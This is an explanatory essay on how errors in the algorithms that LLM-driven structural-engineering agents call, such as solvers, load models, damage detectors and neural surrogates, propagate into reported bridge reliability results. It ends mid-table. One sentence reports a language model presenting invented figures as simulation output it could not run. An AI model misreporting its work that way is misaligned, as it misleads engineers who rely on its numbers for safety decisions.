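# Responsibility for errors in the specialised algorithms that AI engineering agents use

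## How a language model runs engineering algorithms

An AI engineering agent is a computer system that takes an engineer's request in ordinary language, selects specialised algorithms that can answer it, runs them in order and writes up the result. A large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to generate text, selects the algorithms and writes up the result. The algorithms do the calculations, such as working out the stresses in a bridge deck or searching sensor readings for signs of damage. Engineers relied on calculation programs for decades before language models existed, and a result could never be better than the program that produced it. With an agent, an engineer can get a number from a chain of algorithms without choosing, configuring or even seeing any of them, so when the number is wrong, it is harder to tell where the error arose and who should be held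 responsible.

Each specialised algorithm that an AI engineering agent calls is a *tool*. The *planner*, or orchestration layer, is the language model and surrounding code that together choose, order and call the tools and report the result. The planner, tools, stored models and data, and user interface form the *platform*. Two recent platforms come from *structural health monitoring*, which means judging a structure's condition from sensor measurements taken while the structure is in use.

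### One request from start to finish

In *SHM-Agents*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a platform they built at the Harbin Institute of Technology and tried on a six-lane, long-span cable-stayed bridge in China. Eleven accelerometers record the bridge's movement 50 times a second, and a weigh-in-motion system collects data on passing vehicles. Before anyone can ask a question, an operator uploads a computer model of the bridge, the traffic records and the construction and inspection documents. The platform then automatically trains several of its tools on this material. The planner runs on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that newer models have long since overtaken.

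In one of the paper's ten worked examples, a user asks how much fatigue damage half an hour of traffic does to the bridge. The request goes first to the Architecture node. (A node is a component with a fixed job, usually a language-model prompt plus some code.) This node's prompt describes the tools and includes some sample tasks, and the node outputs a plan. Here the plan is to generate 1,800 seconds of traffic and then calculate the fatigue damage from it.

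The Allocate node turns the first step into a command for the vehicle load node, one of eight "skill" nodes that hold the tools. The vehicle load node samples half an hour of vehicles from a statistical model of the bridge's traffic, stores them as V_load and returns a message that it has finished. The Allocate node then sends the fatigue node a command to use V_load. If a tool returns an error, the Allocate node can rewrite the command. The fatigue node saves its result and draws a diagram. The Summary node then writes the reply, which consists of the diagram and a statement that the calculation succeeded.

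An algorithm module behind the nodes lists each tool's purpose, required inputs and an example of its output. A separate data module tracks every variable. Because the tools do not all accept one another's formats, small language-model agents inside the data module write and run Python scripts to convert data as it passes between tools.

The user in this example supplied only a duration. Whoever prepared the configuration had already chosen the traffic records, and whoever wrote the fatigue tool had chosen how it estimates damage, but neither choice appears in the printed reply.

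### What the tools calculate

Accelerometers drop out, drift and pick up noise, so most requests that use sensor data begin with a fault check. SHM-Agents cuts the record into segments and plots each one, and a neural network classifies each plot as normal or as one of several kinds of fault. A repair algorithm then fills the faulty segments using the data before and after them. The filled-in values are estimates, but they go to the next tool mixed in with real measurements.

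Modal identification finds the frequencies at which a bridge naturally vibrates, the shape of each vibration, and how quickly it dies away. Engineers care about these properties because a loss of stiffness shifts them, but so does a change in temperature.

Finite-element analysis divides a structure into many small pieces with simple behaviour, then solves the equations that join them to find how the whole structure moves under a given load. SHM-Agents passes this work to Ansys, a commercial package. Model updating adjusts the stiffnesses and other properties in a finite-element model until its calculated behaviour matches the sensor measurements.

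Vehicle load modelling uses weigh-in-motion records to generate artificial traffic with the same statistics as the real traffic. Fatigue calculation estimates how much of the steel's life such traffic uses up. Steel can crack after many repetitions of a load that is too small to break it when applied once.

Reliability calculation estimates how likely a structure is to fail when its loads and strengths are uncertain. The analyst writes a limit-state function, typically strength minus load, which is zero or negative when the structure fails, and gives each uncertain quantity a probability distribution. The failure probability P is the probability that the function is zero or negative. Engineers usually quote it as the *reliability index* β, where P = Φ(−β) and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. In one SHM-Agents example, β is 2.91, which corresponds to a failure probability of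 0.18%. The European design code's reference value of 3.8, for the ultimate limit state over 50 years, corresponds to about 1 in 14,000. A modest error in β therefore causes a large error in the failure probability.

Damage detectors learn how a bridge normally responds and flag deviations. Bao and colleagues include damage identification and model updating among the tasks in their abstract, but in their conclusion they list both among the algorithms still to be implemented.

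### The case for leaving the calculation to trusted software

Engineers have reason to trust a program after two kinds of checking. *Verification* means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, for instance by running it on a simple beam whose deflection a textbook formula gives exactly. *Validation* means checking against reality that a model is accurate enough for a stated use. For example, engineers might park lorries of known weight on a bridge and compare how far the deck sags with the model's prediction. A program can pass every verification test and still use the wrong model of the bridge. A tool's *domain of validity* is the range of structures, loads and data for which somebody has shown it to be accurate.

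Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026) argue in *DUCTILE* for putting language models on top of software that engineers already trust. They argue that conventional automation is brittle. A script that links two programs breaks when a supplier changes a file format or renames a part, and engineers lose time fixing it. A language model can handle such changes, but it may respond differently to the same input. A deterministic solver returns the same output every time, and the company has already verified it. They therefore want the model to interpret the documents and adapt the inputs, the verified tools to do the engineering computations, and the engineer to review the plan and judge the result. The model has to call the right tools and leave a record that an auditor can follow, but on this view it doesn't need to be good at structural mechanics itself.

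They tested the idea at GKN Aerospace on load data for a jet-engine component. The new data differed from the old in four ways: a different file format, imperial instead of metric units, new names for some points on the model, and a correction factor of 1.04 on one force component. The change of units and the correction factor would have made a conventional script produce wrong loads without warning. The agent handled all four differences in all 10 runs. By the formula that Pradas-Gómez and colleagues use, 10 passes in a row on this one scenario show with 95% confidence only that the success rate exceeds 0.05^(1/10), or about 74%. Showing 99% at the same confidence would take 299 passes in a row.

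*Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform in which the reliability index β comes only from solver runs, and compares it with direct answers from a language model on 20 problems. The median error in the failure probability was 3.8% for the platform and 76.6% for the direct answers. In one direct answer, the model presented its figures as simulation output, although it could not run a simulation. The comparison somewhat overstates the platform's advantage, because the model was a small open one with its reasoning mode switched off.

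Kodathala and Vunnam (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?*, tested six commercial models from late 2025 on 100 equations and also found that a solver helped, cutting the average error by about three quarters. But almost all of that improvement came from one group of problems, on diode circuits. And their solver stopped when it came close to the known answer, which a working engineer would not have.

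Models have also become much better at writing the calculation code themselves. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), the best model implemented specified finite-element computations correctly in 87.1% of single attempts. Trusted tools still have an advantage, because about one attempt in eight failed and newly written code has no record of verification.

Designers differ on how strictly to separate the two kinds of work. In *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026), language models derive the information for a finite-element model and then write the scripts that drive each commercial package. *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS* (2026) separates them more strictly. The language model only fills in a fixed form with a few fields, and none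 of its code reaches the solver.

Most platforms are less strict than that. In the GKN test, a script that the model had just written converted the units and applied the 1.04 factor, so the planner's own work affected the loads. SHM-Agents has a general-purpose node that writes and runs Python for tasks that the other tools do not cover, such as fitting a probability distribution to temperature readings.

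The argument also assumes that the tools deserve trust, which is harder to justify for SHM-Agents than for a jet-engine maker's certified software. Of its six nodes with dedicated numerical tools, only the one that calls Ansys runs a conventional solver. The other five rely on neural networks, including both tools that answered the fatigue request. An engineer cannot verify a trained network against a textbook formula, as they could a beam program, so confidence in it has to come mostly from validation on data similar to what it will process in use.

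### What the published scores measure

*Multi-Modal Multi-Agent System for Bridge Operation and Maintenance* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes BOMMA, another platform from Harbin, which runs on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its planner splits an instruction into actions and gives them to subagents that can work at the same time. A damage check that takes a few minutes therefore doesn't have to wait for vehicle tracking on video, which can take up to half an hour. Each subagent also explains its result in writing, using a stored account of the physics behind the tool. For maintenance advice, the platform searches a network of facts that a language model extracted from past inspection reports.

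Unlike SHM-Agents, BOMMA has working damage detectors. One infers from the sensor readings which vehicles are on the bridge, then reconstructs what the sensors should have read. If the mismatch at a sensor exceeds a threshold, it reports damage there. A second detector predicts one type of structural response from a different type and treats a lasting gap between prediction and measurement as a sign that the structure has changed.

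Both papers report high scores. Bao and colleagues report an "operational accuracy" above 95% for SHM-Agents with GPT-4o, but they neither define the term nor describe a test set, so the number could be the share of completed runs, correct plans or something else. They did check one tool's output against known data by corrupting some good sensor data and comparing the repaired version with the original in a figure. The other examples show that the platform ran and produced an answer.

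Luo and colleagues wrote 3,492 test instructions, of which 2,460 were simple (one tool each) and 1,032 composite (two to five tools). Their main measure is *scheduling recall*, the share of the expected tool calls that the platform made successfully. A call counts if the tool and its settings match the request and a result comes back. BOMMA scored 85.37% on simple instructions, which works out at 2,100 of the 2,460, and 99.40% on composite ones.

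The harder tasks probably scored higher because of the mix of users. More than a third of the simple instructions came from people who knew the tools only by name and tended to leave out necessary details, compared with a fifth of the composite ones. The vehicle-tracking tool was affected most, with a recall of 58.26%. Another 412 of the composite instructions came from experienced users whose shorthand the platform had in memory, so that "routine inspection" stood for an agreed set of tools. When Luo and colleagues removed the memory, recall on those 412 fell by about 51%. The platform therefore scored 99.40% with many of its users' habits already in memory.

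None of this shows whether the engineering answer was correct. If the damage detector runs with the right settings but misses a crack, the call still counts as a success. Luo and colleagues also measured how often users had to step in, how long tasks took and how closely the platform's explanations resembled those by the tools' developers (95.35% on a standard measure of text similarity). For the tools' accuracy, they refer readers to the papers that introduced them.

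Jeon and colleagues' platform completed all 20 problems, a perfect score for execution, but one of its answers was badly wrong. For a bridge girder, it returned β = 3.03 where the reference solution was 2.00, which understates the probability of failure by a factor of about 19. The planner had picked a fast method that approximates the boundary between safety and failure as flat, and for this girder the boundary was strongly curved. This was a *setup error*, in which the planner chooses the wrong tool or gives the right tool the wrong problem. A *tool error* is a wrong result from a tool that the planner chose and set up correctly. The girder result was also a *silent error*, because it arrived in the expected format with no error message.

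Bao and colleagues concede in their list of limitations that "the ultimate results are contingent upon the performance of the specialized algorithms themselves". If so, an engineer who receives a number from such a platform needs to know how an error in one algorithm can pass through the others and affect that number, who is responsible if it is wrong, and what somebody must check before anyone relies on it.

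## Errors inside the specialised algorithms

Tools differ in how large their errors can be and in how much is known about those errors. Engineers have decades of experience with finite-element solvers and good methods for estimating their errors, but a neural network that estimates fatigue damage on one particular bridge may have no error figure.

### Finite-element solvers

A finite-element solver takes a mesh of small elements, material properties, supports and loads. It calculates displacements, then uses them to work out stresses and internal forces. A wrong stress can come from the mesh, the model's assumptions or a bug in the program.

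Inside each element, the solver approximates the displacement with a simple formula, such as a straight line or a parabola. The true displacement is more complicated, and the difference between the two is the *discretisation error*. Smaller elements reduce it, so an analyst can estimate its size by running the same model on several meshes.

Suppose the computed peak stress in a steel plate is 180 megapascals (MPa) on a coarse mesh, 195 MPa with elements half the size, and 198.75 MPa when the element size is halved again. The changes are 15 and 3.75 MPa. If the error is proportional to h^p, where h is the element size, each halving divides both the error and the change between successive results by 2^p. So 2^p = 15/3.75 = 4, and the order of convergence p is 2. Further halvings would add 3.75/4, then 3.75/16 and so on, which sums to 3.75/(4 − 1) = 1.25 MPa. The extrapolated stress is therefore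 200 MPa, so the coarse-mesh result was 10% low, which somebody who ran only that mesh could not have known from the result.

The method works only if the meshes are already fine enough for the error to shrink in this regular way. It also fails at a perfectly sharp inward corner, where the theoretical stress is infinite and the computed value keeps climbing as the analyst refines the mesh.

Refining the mesh doesn't expose a wrong modelling assumption. If the analyst treats a bearing as free to slide when rust has locked it, finer meshes converge on the correct solution for a bridge whose bearing still slides. The analyst has to validate the model against the real bridge to find the mistake.

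Refinement doesn't always remove the error caused by a bug either, but it sometimes reveals the bug. If theory predicts p = 2 for a certain element and the program shows p = 1 on a smooth problem with a textbook solution, the code probably contains a mistake. NAFEMS (2016), an international association for engineering simulation, reports that one of its founders, John Robinson, found both coding and modelling errors commonplace in the early 1970s. Users of the big commercial solvers have had fifty years since then to find the bugs, but an engineer modelling a new bridge can still make modelling mistakes.

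### The loss of Sleipner A

Sleipner A is a North Sea gas platform whose first concrete base sank in a Norwegian fjord on 23 August 1991, while a crew was lowering it to prepare for fitting the deck. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) describes the base as a cluster of 24 hollow cells, 110 metres high. Where the cells met, their walls enclosed small triangular shafts called tricells. These were open at the top, so they filled with water as the base went down, and the water pressed outwards on their walls. About five metres short of the planned depth, one of those walls broke under roughly 65 metres of water. The pumps couldn't keep up, and the base sank and imploded. Nobody was hurt, but the loss totalled about $700 million.

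SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that advised the owner's inquiry, blamed a serious error in the finite-element analysis combined with poorly anchored reinforcement. According to a summary accompanying an excerpt from its report, the analysis understated the shear stresses by 47%. (Shear makes one slice of a wall slide past the next.) NAFEMS puts the figure at about 45%. If the analysis was 47% low, the real shear was about 1.9 times the calculated value (1/0.53). The designers had used NASTRAN, a popular commercial program, but the summary attributes the error to an inaccurate finite-element approximation of the tricell, which makes it a discretisation error rather than a bug.

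A NAFEMS benchmark exercise on the tricell explains how stresses can be wrong in this way. With ordinary elements, the stresses satisfy equilibrium only approximately, so the shear on a cut through the wall may not balance the water pressure that causes it. A finer mesh reduces the imbalance. An engineer can also use the forces at the corners of the elements instead of the stresses, since those forces do balance the load, or work out the shear by hand. A symmetrical wall of span L under a uniform pressure w carries a shear of about wL/2 at each end, whatever the mesh.

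The strength calculation also erred in the unsafe direction. The designers used a formula from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code, which overestimated how much compression in the wall added to its strength. It predicted failure at 120 metres of water, almost twice the depth at which the wall broke. Because they had underestimated the shear and overestimated the strength, the designers saw no need for stirrups (steel links that resist shear) at that height, so the stirrups stopped just below the point of failure. Collins and colleagues calculated that continuing them upwards would have let the tricell carry about another 20 metres of water.

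Sleipner is relevant to automated platforms because of how its checks failed. The design software examined several thousand locations under several hundred load cases and listed the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. Because of the two errors, the list omitted the ends of the tricell walls. The project's expensive formal quality assurance didn't catch the problem either. After the accident, Collins and Vecchio ran a more realistic model of cracked concrete, which predicted failure at 62 metres on its first run. The builder's full-scale tests on eight sections confirmed the cause, according to Industriminne Draugen's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). The replacement base had to be ready quickly, so its engineers designed it by hand with slide-rule-era methods, and they had built most of it before the new computer results arrived.

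An error like Sleipner's in the finite-element model that an operator uploads to SHM-Agents would affect every answer that the platform calculated from it.

### Traffic load models

A load model can generate artificial traffic and estimate the heaviest traffic that a bridge will carry. It uses records from weigh-in-motion sensors in the road. A moving lorry bounces on its suspension, so its wheels may press on a sensor with much more or much less force than they would at rest.

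The European specification for these systems, COST 323, sorts them into accuracy classes. A class A(5) system must measure the gross weight of most vehicles to within 5%, a B(10) system to within 10% and a C(15) system to within 15%. The limits for single axles, which are harder to weigh, are 8%, 15% and 20%. The main US standard, ASTM E1318, requires Type I systems to measure 95% of gross weights to within 10% and 95% of axle loads to within 20%.

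A badly calibrated sensor shifts every weight in the same direction. Random errors cancel out in the average over thousands of lorries, but they stretch the recorded distribution, so the heaviest vehicles appear heavier than they are. Suppose loaded lorries average 40 tonnes with a standard deviation of 3 tonnes, and the sensor adds a random error with a standard deviation of 4 tonnes. The recorded weights then have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5 tonnes. If the weights follow a normal distribution, one lorry in a thousand actually exceeds 49.3 tonnes, but the level calculated from the records is 55.5 tonnes. This error is on the safe side, unlike a calibration that reads 10% low.

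Designers also need loads far rarer than anything in the records. The European bridge code sets its main traffic load at roughly the level that traffic reaches once in 1,000 years, while a monitoring system may have a year of data or less. Analysts fit a curve to the heaviest recorded events and extend it. One common form is

x(T) = a + σ(T^ξ − 1)/ξ,

where x(T) is the level that the load reaches on average once in time T, and the shape parameter ξ controls how quickly the curve flattens out. Take a load that reaches 100 units once a week and 110 once a year. The 1,000-year load is then 120 if ξ = −0.1, 127 if ξ is zero (the limiting case) and 140 if ξ = 0.1. All three curves agree exactly on the weekly and yearly loads, and one year of data can't tell an analyst which to believe.

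SHM-Agents generates its traffic with a normalising flow, a neural network that learns to turn simple random numbers into samples that resemble the data. The flow has the same problem with rare events, since the records contain few or none to learn from. Bao and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the flow. The damage figure in their fatigue example also depends somewhat on chance, because the half-hour of traffic behind it is one random draw from the model. Another half-hour could easily contain more heavy lorries and give a higher figure.

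### Sensor repair and modal identification

The platform's sensor-fault check comes from Pan, Bao and Li (2023), in *Transfer learning-based data anomaly detection for structural health monitoring*. They trained a neural network on labelled plots of sensor data from one bridge, then retrained it with a small part of the data from another. On data from two real long-span bridges, the retrained network worked better than the original when there were few labelled examples. *Anomaly Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* presents another such classifier, which was 86% accurate on data from a large Chinese cable-stayed bridge, mislabelling about one case in seven, and beat the other methods in its comparison.

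If the classifier misses a fault, bad data go on to the next tool. It may be worse if the classifier labels a real but unusual event, such as a cable snapping, as a fault, because the repair algorithm then replaces the evidence of that event with an estimate of normal behaviour. SHM-Agents runs the classifier again on the repaired data, but this only tests whether the data now look normal. A repair algorithm that pasted in any ordinary stretch of vibration would pass.

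Modal identification then estimates the bridge's natural vibrations, or modes, from the repaired acceleration records. In the SHM-Agents example, the platform filled in one missing sensor channel before reporting the first three frequencies as 0.048, 0.053 and 0.071, with no units or margin of error.

If those figures are in hertz, the first two modes are only 0.005 Hz apart. In *A mechanics-informed neural network method for structural modal identification*, Liu and Bao tested how close two modes can be before the group's method can no longer separate them. The limit was 0.0148 Hz in a simulation and 0.0761 Hz on a real long-span structure, compared with 0.0508 Hz and 0.1622 Hz for traditional methods. The gap between the two modes in the platform's reply would therefore be about one-fifteenth of the smallest gap the method had resolved on that real structure. The figures may be in another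 unit, or this bridge's modes may be unusually easy to distinguish, but an engineer can't tell from the reply.

Another example tracks the frequencies over time in one-minute windows. A bridge swinging at 0.048 Hz completes fewer than three cycles in a minute. As a rule of thumb, a record of length T can separate frequencies about 1/T apart. For one minute that is 0.017 Hz, more than three times the gap between the platform's first two modes.

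Even a good method gives different answers on different days, because the bridge itself changes. A monitoring system on a footbridge at Tufts University in Massachusetts recorded five minutes of vibration every hour from January 2010 to March 2012, producing 8,721 sets of modes. According to *Accounting for Modeling Errors and Inherent Structural Variability*, temperature affected the frequencies significantly and the strength of the shaking affected them moderately. The review *Structural Health Monitoring in Composite Structures* lists a bridge whose first frequency varied by 5% within 24 hours, and a 46-metre girder bridge whose frequencies fell by 5.4% under the weight of heavy traffic. An engineer who sees a 5% drop in frequency can't conclude much without knowing the temperature and the traffic.

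### Model updating

The difficulty with model updating is that more than one set of stiffnesses may match the measured modes.

Picture two equal weights in a row. A spring of stiffness k₁ connects the inner weight to a wall, and a spring of stiffness k₂ connects the two weights. If each mass is 1, the squares of the two natural frequencies (in radians per second) are the solutions λ of

λ² − (k₁ + 2k₂)λ + k₁k₂ = 0.

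This becomes λ² − 6λ + 4 = 0 both when k₁ = 4 and k₂ = 1 and when k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 2. Both models reproduce the measured frequencies exactly, but the spring at the wall is twice as stiff in the first. An engineer looking for damage near the wall could get either stiffness.

In this case, the mode shapes show whether k₁ is 4 or 2. In the slower vibration, the outer weight moves 4.2 times as far as the inner one if k₁ = 4, and only 1.6 times as far if k₁ = 2. But measuring this requires a working sensor on each weight. A finite-element model of a real bridge can have hundreds of adjustable properties, while the sensors might yield ten or so frequencies and rough mode shapes at a few points. The analyst has to decide which properties may vary, and the "updated" model depends on that decision as well as on the data.

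One response is to use Bayesian updating, which returns a range of stiffnesses and how plausible each one is, instead of a single best model. The hierarchical version in *Accounting for Modeling Errors and Inherent Structural Variability* also allows the stiffness itself to vary between measurements, as it does when the weather changes. The resulting range can be wide, but it shows uncertainty that a single value leaves out.

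Although SHM-Agents has no working updating tool yet, its reliability example ends with a statement that the calculation used "the updated finite element model". A reader who believed that would think somebody had matched the model to sensor data from the bridge.

### Damage detectors

Damage detectors return an alarm or a score, and some also estimate the damage's location and severity. Many track a structure's vibration modes. *Structural Modal Parameter Recognition and Related Damage Identification Methods under Environmental Excitations* (Zhang, Lai and Wang, 2025), a review, starts from the premise that modes accurately describe how a structure moves. But modes also change with the weather, as they did on the Tufts footbridge.

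The best-known evidence comes from the Z24 Bridge, a three-span concrete highway bridge in Switzerland. Researchers monitored it for nearly a year before its demolition in 1998, in air temperatures from −9°C to 36°C. In the last month, they damaged it in stages, which included lowering a pier, tilting a foundation and cutting some of the steel tendons that held the concrete in compression. *Unsupervised Learning-Based Anomaly Detection for Bridge Structural Health Monitoring* (Abraham, Tran and colleagues, 2026) lists the ranges of the bridge's first four frequencies. The last column here compares the lowest values before and after damage.

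| Mode | Undamaged (Hz) | Damaged (Hz) | Fall in the lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.81–4.38 | 3.75–4.12 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 4.98–5.89 | 4.51–5.18 | 9.4% |
| 3 | 9.60–11.20 | 9.41–10.39 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 10.24–12.09 | 9.81–10.98 | 4.2% |

While the bridge was undamaged, its frequencies varied by 14% to 18%. Serious, deliberate damage took the first frequency only 1.6% below its undamaged minimum. A reading of 4.0 Hz could come from either the damaged or the undamaged bridge. The second frequency is more helpful, since some readings from the damaged bridge were well below any from the undamaged bridge. The two columns aren't fully comparable, because the damage tests took about a month and so missed most of the year's weather.

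Other analyses of Z24 also find that temperature has a larger effect than damage, but their figures differ. *On the application of topological data analysis* (2022) puts the effect of temperature at about 30% and that of damage at about 7%. The 30% is hard to reconcile with the ranges in the table. Large temperature effects aren't unique to Z24. *Structural Health Monitoring of a Prestressed Concrete Bridge* cites measurements from 1994 to 1997 on the Westend bridge in Berlin, where temperature shifted the frequencies by up to 10%.

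Detectors therefore try to learn how the weather affects the measurements and subtract that effect. Researchers tried this on a 50-metre concrete bridge in Hamburg, where they placed sandbags at midspan to simulate damage. *Data Set of Load Tests and Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) shows that 2,160 kg of sandbags barely changed the bridge's natural frequencies. *Feature Reconstruction and Monitoring of Load Test Data under Varying Environmental Conditions* (2026) uses six strain sensors and one temperature sensor on the bridge instead. After its method removes the effect of temperature from the strain data, the effect of the sandbags is still detectable. This is encouraging, although the sandbags added weight rather than reducing stiffness as real damage does.

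Abraham and colleagues' own detector combines two methods that learn normal behaviour from undamaged data. Principal component analysis captures straight-line relationships among the measurements. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each measurement and tries to rebuild it, can also capture curved ones. Both methods flag measurements that they rebuild badly. On Z24 data, the combination caught 88% of the damaged cases, and 95% of its alarms were correct. It raised false alarms on about 4% of the undamaged cases, compared with about 10% for an older method.

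These are good scores on an easy version of the problem. The test used only 96 recordings, half of them from the damaged bridge. As Abraham and colleagues acknowledge, the temperature varied only mildly during those recordings, so the test left out the freezing weather that causes much of the trouble at Z24. They also included about 5% of the damaged recordings in the training data, and the owner of a healthy bridge would have no such recordings.

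Because real damage is rare, the even split between damaged and undamaged recordings makes the share of correct alarms higher than it would be in practice. Suppose a detector catches 90% of damage, raises a false alarm on 5% of sound structures, and checks 10,000 structures, 1% of which are damaged. It would flag 90 of the 100 damaged structures and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, would be correct. At the same 1% prevalence, the share of correct alarms from Abraham and colleagues' detector would fall from 95% to about 18%.

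An alarm from such a detector raises the chance of damage from 1% to 15%, which may well justify sending an inspector. But a platform that reports "damage detected" after each alarm would be wrong about five times out of six. Requiring two alarms in a row would help a lot if the errors were independent, since the chance of damage would then rise to about 77%. Often they aren't. For example, a cold week that causes a false alarm on Monday will probably cause another on Tuesday.

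Reducing false alarms requires examples of real damage to test on, and few exist because bridge owners rarely allow deliberate damage. Some researchers therefore simulate it. *Damage identification for bridges using machine learning* (2024) uses a finite-element model of KW51, a railway bridge in Belgium, to calculate the bridge's frequencies under nine kinds of partial failure. In the data for one test, the damaged examples come from the model, while 39 of the 40 intact examples are real measurements. A network could score well on such data by learning to distinguish simulations from measurements, without learning anything about damage.

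New field tests help, but they tend to be short. Researchers damaged the Ponte Moesa Campagnola, a decommissioned Swiss road bridge, in controlled steps during a four-day monitoring campaign. A test that short can show how damage affects a bridge, but not how those effects compare with the effects of a winter. The paper *Ponte Moesa Campagnola* also notes that finding the location and extent of damage is much harder than detecting that something has changed, again largely for lack of labelled examples.

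### Learned substitutes for solvers

A finite-element run on a large bridge can take minutes or hours, and a reliability calculation may need many thousands of runs. Engineers therefore train a neural network on a limited number of solver results and use it in place of the solver. SHM-Agents uses such networks in two of its tools. The fatigue tool estimates damage in ribbed steel decks under passing vehicles, and the reliability tool predicts whether the structure fails for a given combination of loads and strengths.

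Such a substitute can be excellent on cases like its training examples and poor elsewhere. For example, the deflection of a beam is proportional to 1/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of its stiffness that the beam has lost. Suppose somebody fits a straight line to solver results for losses between 0 and 10%. At a 5% loss, the line is only 0.3% too high, so tests within the training range would make it look accurate. At a 50% loss, the true deflection is 2 times the original, but the line gives 1.56 times, which is 22% too low. Neural networks fit curves much better than a straight line does, but they also have no examples to guide them outside the training range. The severe damage that an engineer most wants to know about is likely to fall outside that range.

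Xiang, Chen and colleagues warn in *An active learning method combining deep neural network and weighted sampling* that the accuracy of these substitutes depends heavily on which points the analyst picks for training. They use *active learning* to choose the points, as does the SHM-Agents reliability tool. The algorithm trains a first network, looks for the points that matter most to the result, runs the real solver there and retrains. The SHM-Agents version finds those points by running the network repeatedly with some of its connections switched off at random and looking for where the predictions disagree, which indicates uncertainty. This works well if the predictions disagree where they are inaccurate, but they can also agree and be wrong for cases unlike any in the training data.

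Because failures are so rare in reliability calculations, a correct report of 99.9% accuracy can be badly misleading. In the platform's example, the failure probability is 0.18%, or 180 failures in 100,000 random samples. Suppose the network classifies 99.9% of the samples correctly, and the 100 it gets wrong are all failures that it classifies as safe. The calculated failure probability then falls to 0.08%, less than half the true value, and β rises from 2.91 to about 3.16.

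The platform's ten-year forecast is harder for the substitute to get right, because the input file includes a corrosion model that thins the bridge's cables each year. Unless the training points covered thinner cables, the substitute's error could grow over the ten years. Bao and colleagues publish the curve of rising failure probability, but no comparison with direct solver runs for either this tool or the fatigue network.

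Building the laws of mechanics into the network helps, though not everywhere. Physics-informed neural networks learn to satisfy the equations of motion as well as to match data, which gives them some guidance where there are no examples. But *固有频率嵌入物理信息神经网络*, a Chinese paper on structural dynamics, finds that ordinary networks of this type have difficulty capturing the rapid components of earthquake shaking, because they learn slow variations more easily than fast ones. Building the structure's natural frequencies into the network substantially improves the calculated displacements, velocities and accelerations in the paper's simulated cases. If those frequencies come from modal identification, any errors in them carry over to the substitute.

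## How errors combine on the way to the reported result

Bao and colleagues describe how their platform should assess a bridge's reliability once it has a working model-updating tool. It would repair the sensor data, identify the vibration modes, update the finite-element model to match them, and calculate the failure probability from the updated model. In the published examples, the tools pass on single values with no margin of error, so each tool treats the previous one's output as exact. An error in the sensor data can grow or shrink at each step and can add to other errors or cancel them.

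### Following an error through the chain

Mathematically, each tool is a function that turns an input into an output. With three tools in a row, the reported result is y = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))), where x is the original data. If x is wrong by a small amount δx, the result is wrong by about

δy ≈ s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × δx.

Each s is a tool's *sensitivity*, meaning how much its output changes per unit change in its input (in calculus, the derivative). If the second tool introduces an error, only s₃ scales it, because the error then passes through only the third tool. The total error in y is roughly the sum of all these contributions.

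Percentages are often easier to follow. If a tool's output is proportional to the pth power of its input, a 1% error in the input causes an error of about p% in the output. For a structure of fixed mass, for example, stiffness is proportional to the square of the natural frequency. If the measured frequency is 5% too low, the inferred stiffness will be about 10% too low, and a deflection calculated from that stiffness will be about 10% too high. (The exact figure is 10.8%, since the formula is accurate only for small errors.)

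Usually nobody knows the actual errors, only how large they are likely to be. The standard reference for this case is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide from a joint committee of international measurement bodies. For two inputs, its formula is

u_y² = c₁²u₁² + c₂²u₂² + 2c₁c₂r u₁u₂.

Here u is the likely size of the error in an input, expressed as a standard deviation, and c is the sensitivity of the final result to that input. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two errors rise and fall together. Suppose each input contributes an uncertainty of 5% to the result, and both sensitivities are positive. The total is 7.1% if the errors are independent (r = 0), 10% if they always move together (r = 1) and zero if they always move in opposite directions (r = −1).

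Leaving out the correlation term can make a result look much more precise than it is. In one of the guide's examples, a laboratory checks ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same reference resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series. If the reference is wrong, all ten values are wrong in the same direction, so their uncertainties add up to 1 ohm. The formula without correlation gives 0.32 ohm. The same thing happens on a bridge if engineers calibrate the weigh-in-motion sensors in every lane with one test lorry and are wrong about its weight.

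Averaging also doesn't remove bias. If N readings each have a random error with standard deviation σ and all share a bias b, the error in their average is b plus a random part of typical size σ/√N. With a random error of 4 tonnes per lorry, the random part shrinks to 0.04 tonnes after 10,000 lorries. If the sensor also reads 2 tonnes low, the average stays 2 tonnes low no matter how many more lorries are weighed. JCGM tells analysts to correct for a known bias instead of quoting a wider margin of error, but they can't correct for a bias that nobody has noticed.

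### What a load error does to the reliability index

If strength R and load S both follow normal distributions and are independent, the reliability index is

β = (mean of R − mean of S) / √(σ_R² + σ_S²).

The numbers in this example were chosen to reproduce the β of 2.91 that SHM-Agents reported, and they don't describe the actual bridge. Suppose strength has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and load has a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 6.7. Then β = 35/12.04 = 2.91, and the failure probability is 0.18%.

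If the true load is 10% higher, with the same relative scatter, its mean is 71.5 and its standard deviation is 7.37. Then β = 28.5/12.42 = 2.29 and the failure probability is about 1.1%, but the platform would still report β = 2.91. The true failure probability is about six times what the reported β implies. A 10% error in the load has such a large effect mainly because β depends on the gap between strength and load, and the extra load takes up 19% of that gap.

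Sleipner's designers underestimated the load effect and overestimated the strength. If the true strength in this example is also 10% lower, with the same relative scatter, β falls to 1.59 and the failure probability rises to 5.6%. On its own, the strength error would multiply the probability by about seven and the load error by six, but together they multiply it by about 30.

*Sensor-Informed Probabilistic Bridge Reliability Analysis* (Adama, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calculation to study errors in monitoring data. Its hypothetical girder has a true β of 2.77, which falls by 0.034 a year. The owner must act when β reaches 2.5, in eight years. The values below follow from the paper's formulas.

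| Undetected error in the load data | Apparent β | Apparent remaining life |
|---|---|---|
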